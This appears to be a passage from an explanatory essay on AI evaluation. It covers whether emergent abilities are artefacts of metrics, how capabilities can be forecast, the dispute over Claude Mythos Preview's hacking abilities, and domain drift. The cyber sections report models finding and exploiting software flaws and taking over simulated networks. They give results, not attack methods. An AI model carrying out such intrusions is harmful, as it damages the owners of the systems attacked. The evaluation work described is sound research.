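*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this caveat into a general explanation. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only an exact match. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

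| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the score. Raising it from 80% to 99% removes fewer errors but adds 79 points. Someone who looks only at the last column will think the model learned the task near the end.

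To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows:

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *L* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *c* and α are constants. The loss is (N/c)^α, and α is negative, so a larger model has a lower loss. If the loss starts at 0.8 and halves with each step up in size, accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and then 61%. The loss falls regularly, but the accuracy seems to rise suddenly around the third model.

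Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test with ten-token answers, even though it can occasionally do the task. Large gaps between the model sizes tested do the same, because the scores in between are missing.

Figures for GPT-3 that Krakauer and colleagues quote fit this account quite well. On three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If the three digits of each answer were independent and equally hard, the models would have got each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The rise from 43% to 93% is large, but the last model is 13 times the size of the one before it. Per doubling in size, single-digit accuracy rose a little less between the last two models than between the first two.

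Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer was four or five digits long, exact-match scores jumped with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

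They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks scored with many different metrics. Another researcher had labelled emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. As a more direct check, they took the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

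Finally, they created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small image networks, including some that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and scored them with deliberately discontinuous metrics, such as counting a rebuilt picture as a success only if its error falls below a cutoff. The image networks then also seemed to gain abilities suddenly. The experiment shows that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced all the jumps in language models.

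### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but says that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use.

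The same is true of agents. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 95% of steps right will finish about 8% of jobs, and one that gets 99% right will finish about 61%. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, which raises both figures. A buyer would be right to treat the second agent as newly useful, even though its reliability per step rose by only four points. But a developer trying to predict the next model should look at reliability per step, where improvement shows up earlier. Schaeffer and Wei are partly answering different questions.

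Researchers disagree about whether smooth metrics remove every jump. Wei gives a counterexample from BIG-Bench, a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size. On some tasks, metrics that give partial credit jump at the same model size as strict ones.

A larger experiment supports Wei on this point. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight datasets, the scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (the general-knowledge test MMLU, the maths test GSM8K, a Chinese exam and a Chinese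 version of GSM8K), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and the Chinese exam with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option, and still found the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training data, way of splitting text into tokens, and model design, so another developer can't use it as a warning threshold.

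Their results also show a weakness of the Brier score, which kept improving even before the models reached the threshold. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random guess gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that assigns 25% to each option gets 0.75, although neither model does better than chance at picking the answer. A smooth Brier curve can therefore reflect less confident guesses as well as more accurate answers, and this may explain part of what happened with LaMDA.

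### What appeared at the threshold

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, provide good evidence that the MMLU jump, if real, was mostly a gain in the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Before any extra training, models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² training operations, about the scale of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model.

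The researchers then fine-tuned the older models, from before November 2023, by giving them a short round of further training on 64,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The models now began to beat chance at around 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 17 times fewer than before, which is the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Accuracy also became much easier to predict from the amount of computing used in training. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of that amount explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it.

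The metric was plain accuracy throughout, so a change of metric can't explain this result. Switching to the Brier score, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested, did not remove the original jump. Removing the lettered options and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer did smooth it. Small models had apparently learned some of the material but couldn't yet use it to choose the right letter. The same result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning data was a large set of maths problems, which may have taught the models some mathematics.

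Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model may never have seen a test question. They don't consider it cheating, but it affects claims about new models. With the same training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning, they found no significant difference between old and new. A buyer could have mistaken what was mostly the effect of practice for a new mathematical ability.

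The format of a question can greatly affect when an ability seems to appear. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable during training. Retrieval worked at 70,000 training steps when the model had to complete a sentence, at 99,000 when it had to choose from several options, and only at 868,000 when the multiple-choice question was negated. An evaluator who used only the negated questions would have dated the model's knowledge too late, at more than 12 times the number of steps needed for sentence completion.

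### Training runs that differ only by luck

Charts of emergence usually show one training run for each model size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

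At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden leap or a fairly straight line, depending on which random seeds they used.

Suppose 40% of training runs at one model size produce a model with a certain ability, and 60% do at the next size up. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the ability only in the larger model and a 16% chance of seeing it only in the smaller one. Otherwise, it will see no change. If only the larger model has the ability, the developer may announce that the larger size made it possible, although 40% of the smaller models would have had it too.

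The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss for the worst token in each answer, so strict grading did not create them. No model could handle the longer numbers until it reached a minimum number of layers or attention heads (the parts that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on). Most runs at that minimum still failed, so a single run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

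They ran a similar experiment on the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid answer, while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all the copies scored around or above the level of guessing. Again, the copies seem to have learned the answer format more than the subjects. The copies shared nearly all of their original training, so the experiment doesn't show how much independently trained large models would differ.

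*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used independent training runs of small models, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a number sequence that had started to repeat. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The larger models learned it earlier on average, but when they learned it varied a lot from seed to seed.

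Baherwani and colleagues studied a model whose probability for the right next number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions. Just as it rose, some attention heads began to pick out the relevant earlier numbers instead of spreading their attention almost evenly. Copying the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later version into the earlier one restored most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the new patterns caused the jump. The main tests used a single prompt for each ability, and the abilities were very simple.

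Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergent" for cases with this sort of internal evidence. In physics, a system shows emergence when a simpler description of it still predicts what it will do. For example, engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe without tracking each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues would require a language model to succeed at a task and to have a new, compact way of representing it inside the network. By this standard, benchmark scores alone can't establish emergence, however steeply they rise, and a sudden jump isn't required. The attention patterns come closer, though they are a long way from a simple theory of a whole model.

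The disagreement has narrowed since 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers still can't generally tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

### Whether anyone can forecast an ability

For a deployment decision, whether developers can predict an ability matters more than what they call it. The experiments don't establish Schaeffer's claim about human-level general AI, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The researchers found smooth curves after the models existed and they knew which tasks to score, while a forecaster has to choose the right measure in advance and work out what it implies for the strict score.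 In 2024, Schaeffer and other researchers published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, on why these capabilities were still hard to predict.

Expert judgement has also failed. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change the GPT-3 team had proposed.

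The usual forecasting method is to train several small models, fit a curve to their scores, and extend it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this method. Only 18 of them (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or suddenly improved.

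The 39% comes from one collection of models and one family of curves, and another collection could give a very different figure. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second research group and found that some trends changed completely. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used different models, a different format and a different number of answer options. On another task, the trend seemed to be missing only because the second group's models were too similar in loss. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve that fit someone else's models will fit its own.

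Extending a curve is no help at all when every existing model is still guessing, because the line is flat. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this. Fine-tuning a weak model on a task makes it start to succeed earlier than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning examples make it start earlier still. Snell and colleagues describe the pattern with two formulas:

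$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C$$

*L* is now the model's training loss, *B* is the score from guessing, and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and *A* sets how fast it rises after that. The researchers fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data and estimate the constants *k*, *a* and *C* from the results. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting value of *E* is their forecast of how low the loss must go before a model can do the task without fine-tuning.

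Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GSM8K and two other tests, using versions of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters saved during training. The forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. In the best cases, the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. That is useful warning, but a developer could still miss an ability by making a larger jump in compute, such as the increase of about 13 times between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models. The researchers also forecast abilities that larger models had already shown, which is easier than forecasting one that no model has yet shown.

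In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution and check, token by token, how well the model would have predicted it. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still predict the crucial steps well when given the text before them. From these predictions the researchers calculate 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top few choices, and give extra weight to some tokens, for example rare ones.

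In one test, they used a combination of these measures to rank 18 models on hard reasoning benchmarks that they had not used to choose the combination. The average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In another test, they used the early stages of a training run to forecast accuracy later in the run, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Wei had written that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict strict scores, but these results provide some for tasks with worked solutions.

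A finished model can also do more than its basic training suggests, because later training for following instructions or reasoning can raise scores a lot. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates how high the best models with a given amount of basic training tend to score after this later training, rather than how a typical model scores. Someone worried about misuse needs that upper estimate more than the average.

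Few of these studies check how often a forecast raises a false alarm. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) does so in very small models for one simple ability, induction, which means noticing that a sequence is repeating and continuing it. Before a model can do this, one of its attention heads normally learns to attend to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seed and used the appearance of this head as an alarm. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training time, and the models triggered it in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the ability. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

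Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm didn't go off for any of them. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Because a precursor can be useful for something other than the ability it is supposed to predict, the method also needs a second sign. Requiring an early improvement in the model's copying removed the false alarms. Howe's method works only when researchers already know the precursor, and nobody has a list of precursors for hacking or biological weapons design.

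### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator should report a strict metric and a smooth one for the same outputs. The strict score shows whether the model is good enough to use, and the smooth score shows whether a failing model is getting closer to success. The probability of the right answer is often a better smooth measure than the Brier score, which a model can improve just by becoming less confident. For agents, a smooth measure can be the number of stages of a job the model completes. If the strict score is zero, the evaluator should also give the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

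Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, the evaluator should try more than one question format and, if the ability would be dangerous, fine-tune the model on some examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that a model that scores no better than guessing can still have learned a lot about the subject. Fine-tuning takes more work than changing the question format and requires suitable data. But if a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous ability, a developer that releases the model's parameters should assume that someone else will fine-tune the model to bring it out.

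Developers should also test versions saved during training, at least for the abilities that would change their decision to release. These tests can give early warning, and they show whether a jump happened within one run or only between two differently trained models. They can also reveal abilities that a model gains and then loses. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports, as a preliminary finding, that a 65-billion-parameter open model could solve some problems partway through training that it could no longer solve at the end. Outside evaluators and buyers rarely get these saved versions, so they have to ask the developer for the results. Repeating a training run with new seeds would answer more questions, but it is far too expensive for the largest models.

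All the forecasting methods here require someone to name the ability first, so they can't predict one that nobody has thought to list. Snell and colleagues need training examples, Patel and colleagues need expert solutions, and Howe needs a known precursor. Evaluators can extend the list with little effort by keeping the tasks that current models fail and running them again on each new model. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that even the largest models scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and considered these the prime candidates for future emergence. Evaluators should also set aside time for experts in a field to use the model without a script, and add whatever they discover to the next round of tests.

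## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, largely because of its hacking skills. Sceptics said Anthropic was exaggerating. Over the next two months, the two sides argued over test results, many of which were sound but measured different things.

### What Anthropic claimed and did

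A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and build exploits for them in every major operating system and web browser, if a user told it to. The paper reported thousands of serious flaws, including one 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning.

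Outsiders couldn't check most of Anthropic's claims because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let it prove it already had the documents in April. It also had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

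The claim about Firefox was more specific. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had turned known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the formal version of this test, which has 250 attempts from 50 groups of crashes and leaves out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the attempt started from. The 181 successes are therefore much weaker evidence of a general ability to exploit flaws than successes on 181 different flaws would be. After Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could exploit four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

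Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They are emergent only in the loose sense that nobody aimed for them. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out training on related tasks. Practice at debugging probably teaches a model a good deal about security flaws, and outsiders can't see the training data to judge how closely it resembled security work.

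Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became common. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks, did not require this. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits had been one of the main reasons for the programme. They were most worried that it could combine several steps into a complete attack. The best-known criticisms, however, were about finding flaws.

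### AISI's first tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided the most useful outside evidence in April. On expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. But each task tests a particular skill in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

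AISI therefore also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 11% to 60%. The average number of steps completed is a better guide to the size of the improvement. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, which is a solid gain but a less dramatic one than going from never finishing to sometimes finishing.

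The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial systems. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so these results are lower bounds.

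### Small models with the right code in front of them

Two days after the announcement, a widely shared experiment already had an important correction. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code, and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight detected the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model identified it fully, another identified it partly, and a third labelled the code sound.

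Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that finds flaws using whatever models suit the task, and Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. The obvious objection is that somebody had already done the searching, and examining one suspicious function is far easier for a model than searching a whole codebase without knowing whether it contains a flaw.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model got every run right. For most of these models, then, a reported flaw was weak evidence of a real one.

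False alarms matter much more in a large search. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches every flaw but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. Its user will get ten real reports and about 500 false ones. Fort accepts this and reasonably argues that the surrounding system has to filter out the errors, but the experiment didn't test such a system.

Anthropic's software had also narrowed the search by having the model rate how likely each file was to contain an interesting flaw, then assigning separate agents to separate files. So Mythos Preview did not search blind, but it did the rating itself, and an agent with a whole file has more to search than a model given one function. Fort also says that the experiment does not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. The small models only reasoned about exploits, and nobody ran the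 results. Fort's work is good evidence that recognising some serious flaws no longer takes an expensive model, but it provides almost no evidence about building exploits.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a widely used tool for transferring data, and its developers had already checked it with several AI scanners. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

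The test was fair in one respect, because the maintainer had no reason to flatter Anthropic. But a short list of findings can mean either that the model is no better than its predecessors or that few flaws were left to find. Later discoveries count against the second explanation. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a community effort after the Mythos scan that found 18 more flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. One had been in the code for 25 years, so the scan must have missed it. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced another batch for October.

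The scan therefore didn't show that curl was nearly free of flaws, and it is some evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview finds every flaw present. Curl is also only one project. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla was a partner in Glasswing, and Firefox is a very different target from curl.

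### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI tried to get beyond individual cases by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Leading models had improved along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model with its score would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

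Even the bottom of the range puts Mythos Preview ahead of schedule, so some of the jump is probably real. But a lead of three months would make it a good release and a lead of 13 months an extraordinary one, and the index isn't precise enough to show which is right. The index also mixes results from different sources. Some benchmarks count a single attempt, while others count a success in any of up to 16 attempts, and many scores come from the developers' own reports. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. It treated 65% as full marks on ExploitGym because the test's creators thought only 60% to 70% of the flaws would allow the required attack. Any ceiling of 50% or higher gave much the same result.

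Someone who had extended the index's trend line in March would have expected a model this good before the end of the year, so the index doesn't support the idea that the ability was unpredictable. Still, losing seven months of preparation could matter a lot to a company planning its defences.

### Why observers disagreed

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, though many people treated them as one. Fort's experiment and the curl scan mainly concern finding, and Epoch AI's index mainly concerns exploiting, so all three can be right. The difference is visible in Anthropic's own data. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It reached the most severe level, complete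 control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

Others were comparing different versions of the model. Outside testers had received an early checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, the early checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the same figure for GPT-5.5. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished 6 of 10, and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes Logan Graham, the head of Glasswing at Anthropic, as saying that the newer checkpoint was the version Anthropic shipped at launch.

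The confusion was understandable because both versions had the same name. The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models that each finished about half their attempts would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Epoch AI's view that the released version was much stronger than GPT-5.5 is more convincing because it also draws on newer and harder benchmarks.

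The older benchmarks had little room left to show a difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. On CyberGym it scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI suspects that this test is also close to its real ceiling. Anthropic reported a wide margin of error for Mythos Preview on its own index of general ability because so few benchmarks were hard enough.

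Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase may reflect both a much better model and more spending, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Separating the model's skill from the effect of spending would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code. Anthropic's test of 7,000 entry points comes closest, since every model got one run at each, although the cost of a run may differ between models.

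On this evidence, the charge of hype is partly justified for the claims about finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding them, and Mythos Preview's advantage may be more that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. The charge is much weaker for the claims about exploits, which mattered more to the decision to restrict access. Whether that decision was right also depends on how quickly defenders could use the extra time.

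### From never to always

AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon stop separating the best models. It then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports a complete reversal between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the next generation. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs:

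| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck can't explain this, since the Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%. But each run counts only as a success or a failure, so, as with exact-match grading, steady progress can look like a leap. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The measure also hides differences between models that always succeed. Both Astra models have perfect records, but the newer one cost about 60% less to complete the task.

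Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on individual skills and found smaller gaps. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Those gaps may understate the difference between the models, because Astra reached the maximum score. Evasion scores hardly differed, at 51% and 52%, though both models had room to improve. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, so weakness at evasion may not have hindered Astra much there. Irregular still describes a sharp overall increase in ability, but Astra did not succeed against the fully hardened targets.

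A mistake in a router's settings also complicates the result, because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the outside. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The mistake was in the network, so it doesn't by itself explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed. But it may have removed an obstacle that would have stopped all three models, in which case a correct set-up would have given all three a score of zero and shown no jump. AISI plans to test the two starting points, with and without a foothold, separately in the next version.

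The new generation is clearly better at attacking this network from that position. It is still unclear how much better it is, and whether it could get in from outside. AISI also switched off OpenAI's safeguards for the test, so the result measures the model's abilities rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. OpenAI made a different decision from Anthropic's in April. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help, and requires extra vetting for users who want fewer restrictions. Whether that was safe enough depends on how well the limits withstand attackers, which Zero Energy did not test.

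## When the test differs from the job

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't show how well it would do against a bank, which has a security team watching its network. Most tests differ from the job in some way like this. Because of this domain drift, a model can pass a sound test and still do badly at the job.

### What can differ

Sometimes the inputs a model receives on the job differ from those in the test. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an American emergency call centre that let people text 911 in 55 languages, with software translating the messages. Two staff members from a local programme for crime victims tried it in Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The software was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while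 most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. The Nepali speaker wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The supplier hadn't given the call centre any evaluation data, but a translation benchmark made of formal Arabic and Devanagari Nepali would have missed both problems.

A job can also involve the same kinds of cases as the test, but in different proportions. The software firm's benchmark might consist mostly of small bug fixes, while its engineers mostly want help with large changes to old code.

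The right answer to the same input may also change. When a new budget changes a tax allowance, last year's answer to a question about it becomes wrong. The relation between input and outcome can also differ between places. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) tested hiring models built at three firms, each on the other two firms' applicants. The models predicted which applicants would still be in the job after 90 days. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who stayed above a random person who left, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The six results ranged from 0.473 to 0.514. People may stay at different firms for different reasons, but differences between the applicants, or models that were weak to begin with, could also explain the results.

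The people and tools around the model may differ from those in the test. Benchmark questions usually contain everything the model needs, but a customer may leave some of it out. An agent that could install any software package during the test may have to work on a company network that blocks installations.

### Correcting for a different mix

A different mix is the easiest of these to correct. If a model's accuracy on each kind of case is the same in the test and the job, its expected score is

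$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

where *w* is the share of cases of kind *k* and *a* is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right. On a test that is 80% easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. In a job that is 30% easy, it will be right 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5% of the time. Reweighting takes two minutes, but it requires separate scores for easy and hard cases, which a single published score doesn't provide.

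The new estimate is less precise. If the test had 500 questions, only 100 of them were hard, and these now carry 70% of the weight, which raises the standard error from about 1.5 points to 3.4. An evaluator who knows the job's mix in advance should test more of the hard cases.

The mix can also change which model is better:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Test, 80% easy | Job, 30% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
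| First model | 95% | 60% | 88.0% | 70.5% |
| Second model | 90% | 72% | 86.4% | 77.4% |

The first model leads by 1.6 points on the test and trails by 6.9 on the job. If one model were better at both easy and hard cases, changing their proportions could not reverse the order.

Reweighting fails when the job contains kinds of cases the test lacks. Suppose a fifth of the job consists of scanned handwritten forms, which the test didn't include, and the rest has the 30/70 mix. The first model will get 56.4 points from the familiar cases and between 0 and 20 from the forms. Its total will therefore be between 56.4% and 76.4%, a range that only a test on handwritten forms can narrow.

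It also fails when the same label means different things in the test and on the job. A benchmark bug may be labelled hard because the code is long, while the firm's hard bugs may be in code that only a former employee understood. The 95% and 60% figures also no longer apply if the right answers have changed since the test.

### The gap on release day and the gap that grows

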